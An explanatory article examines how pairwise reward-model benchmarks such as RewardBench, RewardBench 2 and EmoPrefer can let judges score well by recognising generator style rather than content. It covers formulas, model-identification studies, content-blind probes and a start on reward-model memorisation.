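# Why pairwise reward-model benchmarks can reward style, and what changes when one model writes both responses

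## What is a pairwise reward-model benchmark, and where do its pairs come from?

A pairwise reward-model benchmark tests software that grades the writing of language models. Each item has a prompt and two responses. The benchmark's builders label one response *chosen*, meaning better, and the other *rejected*. The software has to pick the chosen response without seeing the labels, and its score is the share of items it gets right.

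These benchmarks test two kinds of model. A *reward model* reads a prompt with one response and returns a number, higher for a better response. Developers usually make one from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score. An *LLM judge* is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to read two responses and say which is better, often with a written explanation. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, calls the first approach pointwise scoring and the second pairwise scoring. The distinction is loose because developers can also ask an LLM judge to rate a single response out of ten. Here, *judge* means either kind when the difference doesn't matter.

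Developers use judges mainly for training language models and for choosing among their responses. In training, a language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the judge scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. When the scores come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The other use, best-of-N sampling, leaves the parameters unchanged. The language model writes N responses to one prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested 113 reward models this way with N set to 16. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, list similar uses for LLM judges and add the grading of models in benchmarks. In all of these uses, a fault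 in the judge affects the result. If a judge scores long answers too highly, training makes answers longer and best-of-N sampling selects the long ones.

Reward models learn from the same sort of pairs that later test them. For a prompt $x$, training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}})\,-\,r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

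Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. When the scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69, and the model in effect gives each response an even chance of being the better one. When the chosen response leads by 2, its chance of being better rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. The formula doesn't include the reason for the label, so giving higher scores to any feature that tends to come with the chosen response will lower the loss. Language models leave recognisable styles in their text, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may rely on them.

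*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this type. The reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher, by any margin. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of wins, and random scoring would give 50%. Ties complicate this baseline for LLM judges. Malik and colleagues found that judges rating out of ten often give several responses the same score, and in those cases the team split the point between the tied responses. A model scores well below 50% only if it consistently prefers the wrong response. On one RewardBench subset, a reward model from the Zephyr family scored 17.4%.

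### Two sources of labels

One way to decide which response is better is to ask people which they prefer. RewardBench includes a side section of older test sets, many of them labeled this way. People disagree enough that Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on earlier preference sets at 60 to 70%. Some builders use a strong language model instead of people, which is cheaper and still produces a preference.

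The other way is to check which response is correct, as when a program passes or fails its tests or a sum has a right answer. JudgeBench does this, and *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it as a test of objective correctness rather than subjective preference. Preference Proxy Evaluations uses both methods. According to Malik and colleagues, its first part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, and its second part pairs correct with incorrect answers to existing tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

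The distinction matters for *style*, meaning features of presentation such as length, headings, lists, bold text and tone, rather than a response's claims. Someone who asks for travel advice may prefer the answer with clear headings. The label then partly reflects that preference, and a judge that also favors headings is right to do so. But where the label records whether an answer is correct, as with a sum, any credit a judge gives for formatting is an error. This error goes unnoticed when the correct answer is also the better formatted one. RM-Bench, a later benchmark, varies the formatting to expose such errors.

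### RewardBench, subset by subset

The model that wrote a response is its *generator*. A *cross-generator pair* has responses from two different generators, and a *same-generator pair* has two responses from the same one. RewardBench has four main sections and 23 subsets, and its creators built them in quite different ways.

| Section | Subset | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
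| Chat | AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| Chat | AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| Chat | AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003 |
| Chat | MT Bench Easy | 28 | Various models, rating 10 | Various models, rating 1 |
| Chat | MT Bench Medium | 40 | Various models, rating 9 | Various models, rating 2–5 |
| Chat Hard | MT Bench Hard | 37 | Various models, rating 7–8 | Various models, rating 5–6 |
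| Chat Hard | LLMBar Natural | 100 | From human-preference datasets, with edits | From the same datasets, with edits |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | Answer to the prompt | Answer to a closely related prompt |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | Answer to the prompt | Answer to a similar prompt that GPT-4 wrote |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | Answer to the prompt | GPT-4 under instruction to be unhelpful |
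| Chat Hard | LLMBar Manual | 46 | Hand-curated | Hand-curated trick answer |
| Safety | Refusals (Dangerous, Offensive) | 200 | Refusal from GPT-3.5 | Harmful answer from Dolphin 2.0, an uncensored model |
| Safety | XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refusal, several models | Compliance, same models or hand-written |
| Safety | XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Compliance, several models | Refusal, same models or a stock sentence |
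| Safety | Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless answer, several models | Harmful answer, several models |
| Reasoning | PRM Math | 447 | Human reference solution | Wrong solution from a fine-tuned GPT-4 |
| Reasoning | HumanEvalPack, six programming languages | 984 | Correct code by a human | Buggy code by a human |

The counts come from the main table in Lambert and colleagues' paper and add up to 2,985 pairs. An appendix to the same paper gives 2,958, and *RightDiff* (2026) lists 350 pairs for Chat and swaps the totals for Safety and Reasoning.

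Most pairs in the Chat section match a response from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. Some come from AlpacaEval, a test that rates a model by how often its responses beat those of a reference model. GPT-4 Turbo won 97.7% of those comparisons and Alpaca 7B won 26.5%, so the builders took the chosen responses from the first and the rejected ones from the second, then read the pairs to verify them. For the MT Bench pairs, the builders used GPT-4's ratings of individual responses out of ten and paired high-rated responses with low-rated ones. The easiest of these pairs still mostly match a stronger model with a weaker one, and only Vicuna 7B supplied both chosen and rejected responses. In the Hard subset, 15 of the 20 models that supplied rejected responses also supplied chosen ones. But Lambert and colleagues report that the Hard pairs mostly differ in style, such as a short answer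 against a long one, and that they kept the existing label as long as there was some reason for it.

Lambert and colleagues wanted chosen responses to be generally no longer than rejected ones. For AlpacaEval Length, they looked for two models of very different quality whose responses had nearly the same average length, 1,790 characters for Llama 2 Chat 70B and 1,774 for Guanaco 13B. More than ten reward models still scored above 90% on the subset, so a simple preference for longer responses cannot explain those scores. Little else can be ruled out, because the lengths within a pair can still differ when the averages match, and Llama 2 Chat 70B wrote every chosen response, with whatever headings, lists and tone it tends to use. Lambert and colleagues say that the question needs more detailed statistical tests.

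The two responses in a pair can differ in style even when the label has been checked, as PRM Math shows. Its rejected solutions are wrong, but GPT-4 wrote them, while people wrote the chosen solutions. A judge that could tell human mathematics from GPT-4 mathematics could therefore pick the chosen solution without finding the mistake. The paper lists possible spurious correlations in the formats of the reasoning data among its limitations.

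The code pairs avoid this. For HumanEvalPack, introduced in *OctoPack* (2023), people wrote both the working and the buggy programs, which often differ by only a token or two. Four of the LLMBar subsets do something similar in prose. In these subsets, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), the rejected response departs from the instruction but often looks good on the surface. Lambert and colleagues value them because the two answers may share a style and even come from the same version of GPT-4. The subsets were hard for reward models. Starling-RM-34B, for example, scored 96.9% on Chat but 31.3% on LLMBar Neighbor. We can't attribute that whole gap to style, because the rejected LLMBar answers are designed to mislead and the Chat pairs also differ more in quality.

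If human authors count as one writer, the three AlpacaEval subsets, the two Refusals subsets and PRM Math have a fixed writer on each side. Together they hold 937 pairs, a little under a third of the benchmark, but they account for about 40% of a model's score on a plain average of the four sections. Because the sections count equally, each of the 358 Chat pairs counts about four times as much as one of the 1,431 Reasoning pairs. Within Reasoning, mathematics counts as much as all the code. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) recomputed the four-section average for a pool of public models and got values from 47.8 to 95.0.

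### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than its predecessor. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unseen questions that people had asked chatbots. Most prompts come with one chosen response and three rejected ones, and the judge gets credit only if it scores the chosen response above all three, which a random scorer does 25% of the time. The benchmark combines responses from twenty models with some written by people. Malik and colleagues wanted this variety partly because reward models in their tests slightly favoured text from the language model they were built from, so a narrow pool could give some of them an advantage.

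The labels rest mostly on checks of individual responses, and the checks differ by domain:

- Factuality (475 prompts) includes ordinary responses and others from models under instruction to slip in subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted them into accurate and inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the result, and the builders dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed.
- Precise Instruction Following (160) adds a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", and a small program verifies whether each response obeys.
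- Math (183) takes the majority answer across many samples as correct, after which the builders verified every item by hand.
- Safety (450) uses written rubrics for when a model should comply, again with a manual check of every item.
- Focus (495) sets a normal answer against three answers to slightly altered versions of the prompt.
- Ties (102) has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a scoring rule of its own. A judge should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strong favourites among the right ones.

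In one domain, Precise Instruction Following, the builders required all four responses to a prompt to come from the same model. Otherwise, a judge would have to compare a good answer that breaks the constraint with a poor answer that keeps it, with no way to say in advance which should win. For Factuality, they tried drawing the four responses from one model and from several. They saw no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores under the various set-ups correlated above 0.85, so they chose the mixture for consistency with most of the other domains. Even with a correlation that high, individual reward models could rank differently under different set-ups.

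Scores average about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but the format alone, rather than harder content, could account for a good part of the drop. Yue and colleagues tested the language model Qwen3-8B as a plain LLM judge, and it scored 82.4% on RewardBench and 57.0% on the five domains of RewardBench 2 other than Ties. In those five domains, the judge must prefer the chosen response to three rejected ones. A judge that was right 82.4% of the time in each of three independent comparisons would be right in all three 56% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the actual comparisons share the same chosen response and so are not independent.

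### Why builders pair a strong model with a weak one

Checks like these cost money and discard data. Malik and colleagues began with around 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. Wu notes that collecting human preferences also takes a lot of resources and may not scale easily across domains.

Labeling a pair takes little work when one response comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one. If GPT-4 Turbo beats the reference model 98% of the time and Alpaca 7B beats it 26% of the time, then labeling GPT-4 Turbo's response the winner without reading either response will seldom be wrong, and human readers only have to remove the bad cases. Lambert and colleagues report that they lacked human preference data for most subsets, so they obtained pairs semi-automatically and validated them by hand. In the MT Bench subsets, which were first sorted by GPT-4's ratings, the readers removed about 10%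 of the completions.

The pairs kept from AlpacaEval include no *counter-stereotypical pairs*, in which the response from the model that usually wins is labeled worse. Alpaca 7B must sometimes have given a better answer than GPT-4 Turbo, but none of the 100 pairs in AlpacaEval Easy shows this.

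## Why can style alone pick the winner when two different models wrote the responses?

A judge could score 100% on AlpacaEval Easy without weighing a single answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen response and Alpaca 7B every rejected one, so the judge would only have to recognise GPT-4 Turbo's writing and pick it each time. Most benchmarks are less lopsided, but the same shortcut works to some degree wherever three conditions hold:

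- The generators have recognisable styles, so a judge can do better than chance at telling which one wrote a response.
- One generator's responses win more often than the other's.
- The two responses in a pair come from different generators.

A judge can pick the winner by recognising a model's style only if different models wrote the two responses, their styles differ, and one model wins more often. If the styles were alike, the judge couldn't tell which response came from the usual winner. If each model won half the time, telling them apart wouldn't help. If one model wrote both responses, recognising it would favour neither. The judge doesn't need to know which model wrote which response. A preference for headings is enough, as long as the model that usually wins also uses more of them.

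### What a liking for formatting is worth

The simplest judge of this kind always prefers the response with formatting and picks at random when both responses have it or neither does. Suppose generator A formats a share $a$ of its responses, generator B formats a share $b$, and A's response is chosen in a share $q$ of the pairs. Suppose also that formatting is independent of which response is chosen, so A's response is chosen equally often whether or not it has formatting.

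Let $p_A$ be the share of pairs in which only A's response has formatting, and $p_B$ the share in which only B's does. The judge is right in a share $q$ of the former, in a share $1-q$ of the latter, and in half of all the rest:

$$\text{accuracy} = p_A\,q + p_B\,(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p_A - p_B) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (p_A - p_B)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Pairs with formatting on both sides count once towards $a$ and once towards $b$, so they cancel when we subtract, and $p_A - p_B$ equals $a - b$. That gives

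$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a-b)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The result holds even if both generators tend to format the same prompts, as they might when someone asks for a recipe.

Suppose generator A formats 90% of its responses ($a = 0.9$), generator B formats 20% ($b = 0.2$), and A wins 80% of the pairs ($q = 0.8$). If the two format independently of each other, then out of 100 pairs, 72 have formatting only in A's response, 2 have it only in B's, and 26 have it in both or neither. A judge that picks the formatted response, and guesses at random when formatting doesn't differ, gets about 58 of the first 74 pairs right and 13 of the other 26. It is 71% accurate without reading the content. Accuracy falls to 50% if one generator writes both responses, because $a$ then equals $b$, or if A and B each win half the time.

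A judge that always prefers plain text would score 29% on the same pairs, as far below chance as a judge that always prefers formatting would be above it. Real judges also use content, so suppose three judges can each identify the better response in half of the pairs and fall back on style in the other half. The one that prefers formatting scores 85.5%, the one with no style preference scores 75%, and the one that prefers plain text scores 64.5%. The top and bottom judges would be 21 points apart on a leaderboard, even though all three are equally good at checking answers.

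The independence assumption will seldom hold exactly. If people who like headings supplied the labels, a generator's formatted responses will win more often than its plain ones. A more general version needs only two counts, the share $c$ of chosen responses with formatting and the share $r$ of rejected ones:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(c - r)$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.76 and $r$ is 0.34, which gives 71% again. A benchmark's builders can calculate this before running any judge. The general version also shows that using one generator doesn't guarantee 50%, since a model may format its good answers more often than its bad ones.

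### The case against mixed generators

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the practice of pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's to save money. The two responses differ in many respects at once, so the benchmark can't show whether a reward model would notice a small but important error. Liu and colleagues added that reward models could exploit the style of powerful models, in which case a high score would not show resistance to style. They suspected that both faults weaken the link between benchmark scores and the quality of the language models that developers later train.

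In the paper's opening example, a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. A wrong answer, identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition", got 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer, with a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, got 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19. One example can't establish how common this is. But if a strong model had written an answer that was both correct and longer, this reward model would have picked it, and the benchmark would have counted a win for the wrong reason.

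While working on AlpacaEval Easy, a subset of RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues found pairs that differ in this way. In one that they print, the prompt asks how to make chocolate chip cookies. The stronger model's answer opens with "Certainly!" and has a bulleted list of ingredients and ten numbered steps. The weaker model's answer is one plain paragraph, and its recipe calls for 16 chocolate chips. The readers removed this pair because both answers contained factual errors. They removed AlpacaEval pairs for wrong answers, invented expansions of acronyms and ignored formatting instructions, but not for differences in layout. The winner is fixed in this subset, so $q$ is 1. With the same formatting rates as before, a judge that looked only for formatting would score 85%.

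The style difference is reversed in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which set correct human solutions against wrong ones from GPT-4. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning models, notes that the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, and suggests that this may partly explain why reward models score above 95% there. A later test, RewardMATH, replaces the human solution with a GPT-4 rewrite and compares it with nine wrong solutions. Most reward models score around 30% or lower on it. Style can't explain the whole drop, because a reward model that was right 95% of the time in each of nine independent comparisons would win all nine only 63% of the time. The remaining gap between 63% and 30% may come partly from the loss of the stylistic cue and partly from wrong solutions that are harder to spot.

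*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons not to build a benchmark by collecting answers from several models and pairing a correct one with an incorrect one. Models differ in ability, so a weak model's wrong answers may be too easy to identify. They also differ in style, so a judge may choose by style instead of checking facts. Finally, LLM judges tend to favour their own model's text, and this bias is hard to measure or reduce when several models supply the responses.

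These objections describe different faults. When a weak model makes an obvious mistake, the judge can pick the winner from the content of the answers, so the only problem is that the test is too easy. Self-preference affects scores in the same way as formatting, except that the feature the judge favours is similarity to its own writing. This raises the score of a judge built on the model that usually wins and lowers the score of one built on the model that usually loses.

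Tan and colleagues also rank the criteria for judging. A response should first follow the instruction, then be factually and logically correct, and style should count only between responses that pass both tests. If the question is what the capital of Spain is, the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than the true statement "1+1=2" because it at least attempts the question. Under this ordering, a judge that lets headings outweigh a factual error is wrong, even if most readers would have liked the headings.

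Both papers raise the possibility that a reward model could pick the winner by style alone, because of how benchmark builders make the pairs. How well this shortcut can work depends first on how easily the reward model can recognise which model wrote each response.

### How recognisable are language models?

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only two of the five models to tell apart, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

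To see how much of this came from formatting, the team kept the bold text, italics, headings, lists and code blocks and replaced all other text with "xxx". A classifier trained on what was left still identified the right model 73.1% of the time. Accuracy was 77.7% for four smaller chat models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), where guessing would give 25%. It fell to 38.5% for versions of those four models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Those versions mostly write plain text, so the formatting habits seem to come from the later training.

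A classifier can still usually tell which model wrote a response after the formatting is removed. When Sun and colleagues told the four smaller chat models to answer in plain text without lists or bold, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. For the five larger models, accuracy was 88.9% even with the words of each response shuffled into random order, because word choice alone is distinctive. For instance, "certainly" and "such as" are typical of GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" are typical of Claude. Accuracy was still 91.4% after GPT-4o mini paraphrased every response, and 58.1% after it summarized them.

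Newer models are recognisable too. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, on 799 open-ended prompts. They used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features of the text. Using only length, layout, punctuation and repetition, it picked the right model out of eight 52.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Adding word choice, grammar and a numerical summary of meaning raised accuracy to 81.4%. The team then had a language model paraphrase each response in full, cut words from the beginning and end, and removed all formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy was still 55.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with Sun and colleagues' 97.1%, because this study used a simpler classifier, more models and much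 less training data.

Related models are harder to tell apart, though not always. Modarres and colleagues compared four Llama models two at a time, and length, layout and punctuation identified the author only 55% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the same features separated Mistral NeMo 12B from a smaller model derived from it 99.3% of the time, so a builder can't assume that models with a shared lineage write alike. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports that identification from text is sensitive to the prompt, the system instructions and the sampling settings, so a model's style in one benchmark may not carry over fully to another.

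We can apply the formula to these accuracies by replacing formatting with the feature "the classifier attributes this response to A". If a classifier has accuracy $t$ on equal numbers of responses from A and B, then $a - b$ is $2t - 1$. The last column below gives the pairwise accuracy of a judge that always picks the response attributed to A, if A wins 80% of pairs. The classifier for Llama 3.1 70B against Llama 3.3 70B comes from Modarres and colleagues and uses only length, layout, punctuation and repetition. The others come from Sun and colleagues and use the full text.

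| Responses compared | Classifier accuracy | Judge's accuracy if A wins 80% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.3% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 72B | 85.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B | 63.1% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 60.3% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most probable word each time, and the same model with random sampling | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B under two kinds of random sampling | 50.0% | 50.0% |

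For models from different companies, the shortcut scores nearly 80%, the score that perfect knowledge of the author would give. In the last two rows, one model wrote everything and only the method of choosing words differed. The classifier found little to distinguish the responses even then, which supports treating $a$ and $b$ as equal when a builder samples both responses from one model in the same way.

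The table shows how well a classifier can tell from the text which model wrote a response, but a judge may use less of that information. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on thousands of responses labelled with the model that wrote each one, whereas reward models aren't trained to identify the writer. But if one generator usually supplies the chosen response in a reward model's training pairs, the reward model can still learn to favour that generator's habits.

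### Is the generator's identity fair evidence of quality?

Someone might reply that this isn't cheating. If model A's responses win 80% of the time, knowing that A wrote a response is a good reason to think it is better. People reason like this about newspapers and doctors, and a judge that ignored authorship would make more mistakes on the benchmark.

The reply is right about the average, but the judge has to assess the response at hand, and knowing which model wrote it adds nothing beyond that average. A judge that always picks A is right on the 80 pairs A wins and wrong on the 20 it loses. Those 20 are the counter-stereotypical pairs, and they are the ones that need a judge, because the models' win rates are enough to predict the other 80.

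A judge could also combine the evidence from style and content. If style gives four-to-one odds in A's favour, the judge should pick B only when the content favours B by more than four to one. If it finds a doubtful step in A's proof and puts the odds at three to one for B on content alone, it should still pick A. This policy maximises its score on the benchmark, but becomes harmful when developers put the judge to its intended use, because the competing responses to a prompt all come from one model in best-of-N sampling, and usually do in reinforcement learning. The author's identity can't distinguish those responses, but a judge that learned to give four-to-one odds to A's style will still give them to whichever response looks more like A's, and will pass over sound answers as a result.

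Style is also easy to copy. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama model and a base Gemma model on dialogues that ChatGPT had written. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before the fine-tuning, but only 59.8% of the time afterwards. The experiment didn't measure whether their answers became equally good, but it shows that a model can learn another's style from examples alone. A judge that treats a style as a sign of quality can be misled by a weaker model that has learned it.

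Pairs in which the more polished response is wrong show how far a judge relies on appearances. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) builds such pairs to train judges. The stronger model, GPT-4, wrote a variation on an instruction and answered that instead, producing a fluent, detailed answer to the wrong question. The chosen response, from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset, answered the original instruction. The method comes from LLMBar's GPTInst subset, on which Park and colleagues also tested existing judges. As a judge, GPT-3.5 was right on 80.5% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but on only 28.8% of the GPTInst pairs, far below chance. GPT-4o scored 96.5% and 86.4%, so the gap between the two judges grew from 16 points on the ordinary pairs to 58 on the deceptive ones.

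GPT-4o's result suggests that a judge can resist a polished answer when the content is plainly off the point, though these pairs also test attention to the instruction. Training can help too. Park and colleagues made 8,504 pairs in which the rejected response was attractive but flawed, about a third of them by the method above, and added them to 268,000 ordinary preference examples. The resulting judge improved in every category of the benchmarks they used for LLM judges. The ordinary examples matter because a judge trained only on pairs in which GPT-4 loses could learn the opposite shortcut and mark polished answers down.

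Even in benchmarks that nobody designed to mislead, judges may favor the model that usually wins in pairs where it loses. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured all three conditions in a benchmark of emotion descriptions for video clips. Trained judges sided with the usual winner in 63% to 80% of the pairs where the human label favored the other model.

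## How much of a benchmark's score can be reached without judging the content?

One way to find out is to train a predictor on some of the benchmark's labelled pairs and test it on the others, without giving it the text of the responses. Its inputs might be the lengths of the two responses, their counts of headings and bullet points, or the names of the models that wrote them. If this *content-blind probe* scores as well as a judge, the judge's score is not evidence that the judge compared what the responses claim.

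A high probe score shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a particular judge uses it, because two predictors can reach the same score in different ways. Determining whether a judge uses the shortcut requires an experiment on that judge.

### The hypothesis-only baseline

Researchers met the same problem earlier in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer depends on both sentences, but in 2018, teams led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone that did much better than guessing. Crowd workers had helped to write the datasets, and their writing habits made many of the labels predictable from the hypothesis.

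In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured one of these habits in MNLI, a widely used dataset for the task. When the hypothesis contains a negation such as "never" or "not", the pair is a contradiction 53% of the time. Their figures imply a rate of about 28% for the other pairs. A classifier can use this clue without seeing the premise.

The same team then tested whether trained models use such clues. GPT-4o proposed surface patterns without seeing the labels, and the team kept ten that were each associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edited sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. If a model's confidence in the associated label fell after the edit, the model had been relying on the pattern. BERT, an older language model that the team had trained on MNLI, relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a related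 model also trained on MNLI, relied on six.

The pattern most strongly linked to a label was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Removing it had no reliable effect on either model, although the test had only 27 edited examples and could have missed a small effect. So a clue's strength in the data is a poor guide to whether a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava cite an earlier paper on this question, Srikanth and Rudinger's "Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't".

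### A regression that matches trained judges

Yang and colleagues applied the idea to EmoPrefer, where each item has a video clip and two written descriptions of the emotions in the clip. Human annotators choose the more accurate description, and the judge has to predict their choice. In the benchmark's second version, seven systems wrote the descriptions, and each pair comes from two different systems. The team dropped 471 pairs that annotators had called equal, which left 1,625.

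The scores below are weighted F1, a number out of 100 that is usually close to accuracy but is lower for a predictor that always picks the same side. The preferred description is on the same side in 1,000 of the 1,625 pairs, so always picking that side would be right 62% of the time but would have a weighted F1 of 47.

The main probe was a logistic regression on 18 numbers that recorded the lengths of the descriptions and which systems wrote them. An even simpler rule used only the *generator prior*, which is how often each system's descriptions won in the training data. It always picked the description from the system with the higher win rate. The team compared both with two judges it had fine-tuned on the same data. One read only the two descriptions, and the other also received the sound and 12 frames of the video.

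| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 counter-stereotypical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator identity only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Lengths and generator identity | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Generator prior | 64.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text only (Qwen2.5-7B) | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text, video and sound (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
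| The same audio-visual model without fine-tuning | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

The probe scored 65.8 (95% interval 63.2 to 68.2) and the audio-visual judge scored 66.8 (64.4 to 69.1), a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison even favors the judges, because the team kept the best-scoring saved version of each one.

Almost all of the probe's score came from the generators' identities. Adding the response lengths raised the score by only 0.3 points, and the probe did nearly as well on pairs whose lengths differed by less than 15%. When the team shuffled the identities, the identity-only probe fell to 47.3, about the score from always picking the same side.

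Knowing which system wrote each description helps predict the human label because the systems' win rates range from 32% to 79%. Length doesn't account for this range, since the wordiest system wins only 63% of its pairs. Picking the description from the system with the higher win rate matches the human label in 66% of pairs.

The team gave the probe the identity of the system that wrote each description, while the judges had only the text, the video and the sound. But the text alone is nearly always enough to identify the system. A simple classifier based on word frequencies picked the right one out of seven 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. A judge could therefore recover nearly everything the probe was given, though it may not do so.

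### Do the judges take the shortcut?

The last column of the table covers the 552 counter-stereotypical pairs, where the generator prior is always wrong and a judge that guessed at random would score about 50. The two fine-tuned judges scored only 20.4 and 27.5, because they sided with the usual winner in 63% to 80% of these pairs.

The audio-visual model chose the usual winner in 64% of these pairs even without fine-tuning, so it can't have learned the preference from EmoPrefer's labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that it favors the same style as the annotators. Training a judge to write out its reasoning before answering lowered the share to 59%, but also lowered its score on the full set to 59.7.

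Noisy labels could explain part of this pattern. Only one person labelled each pair in the second version, so the annotator may have picked the worse description in some counter-stereotypical pairs. If the usual winner were really better in 85% of pairs and annotators chose wrongly in a quarter of all pairs, the labels would favour the usual winner 67.5% of the time, close to the 66% in the data. A perfect judge would then side with the usual winner in 65% of the counter-stereotypical pairs, because that share of their labels would be mistakes.

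That perfect judge would also agree with 75% of the labels overall, and no judge in the audit scored above 67.2. Noise of this kind therefore can't fully explain the judges' low scores, but a good judge shouldn't be expected to score 50 on the counter-stereotypical pairs. Yang and colleagues recommend using several annotators per pair, which would help separate bad labels from bad judging but wouldn't remove the shortcut. In EmoPrefer's first version, three annotators agreed on every label, but only two systems wrote the descriptions, and probes using length alone or identity alone each scored 79.7.

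The text-only judge provides evidence that doesn't depend on the noisy pairs. It couldn't check a description against the video, yet it did as well as the judge that had the video and sound. On the 310 pairs of similar length, the text-only judge scored 65.6 and the audio-visual judge scored 65.3. Those pairs are too few to rule out a gain of a few points from the video and sound, but the full set shows no clear gain either.

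This still leaves open which qualities of the text the judges responded to. One description can be more specific or coherent than its rival, and a reader could notice this without the video. To separate such qualities from style, the team trained a reward model whose score was the sum of three parts. One part captured the effect of length, another captured the effect of the generator prior, and the training penalised the third for correlating with either. The third part alone scored 50.5, about chance. The team acknowledges that the procedure may have removed real quality along with style, because systems that write better descriptions also write in their own style. A more direct test would be to rewrite the weakest system's descriptions in the style of the strongest and check whether the judges changed their choices.

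The audit gives strong evidence that EmoPrefer has a shortcut, but weaker evidence about how judges use it. The judges follow the generator prior more often than they should if they were weighing accuracy, but the experiments don't show how much of this comes from style. They also cover only fairly small judges and one specialised task.

### How a reward model comes to favour a generator

A reward model could pick up this habit during training. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for signs of it in reward models that they trained on two large sets of human preferences. They used a measure called counterfactual memorisation, which compares how a model treats a pair it has trained on with how it treats the same pair when the training data leave it out:

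$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in training data}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair held out}\,]$$

Here $p$ is the probability the reward model gives to the chosen response being better. If $p$ averages 0.9 when the model has trained on the pair and 0.4 when it hasn't, memorisation is 0.5, and the model has learned the answer to that pair without learning a rule that would have predicted it. To estimate the two averages, the team trained the same reward model 25 times, leaving out a different group of about a fifth of the users each time, so every pair was in the training data 20 times and left out 5 times.

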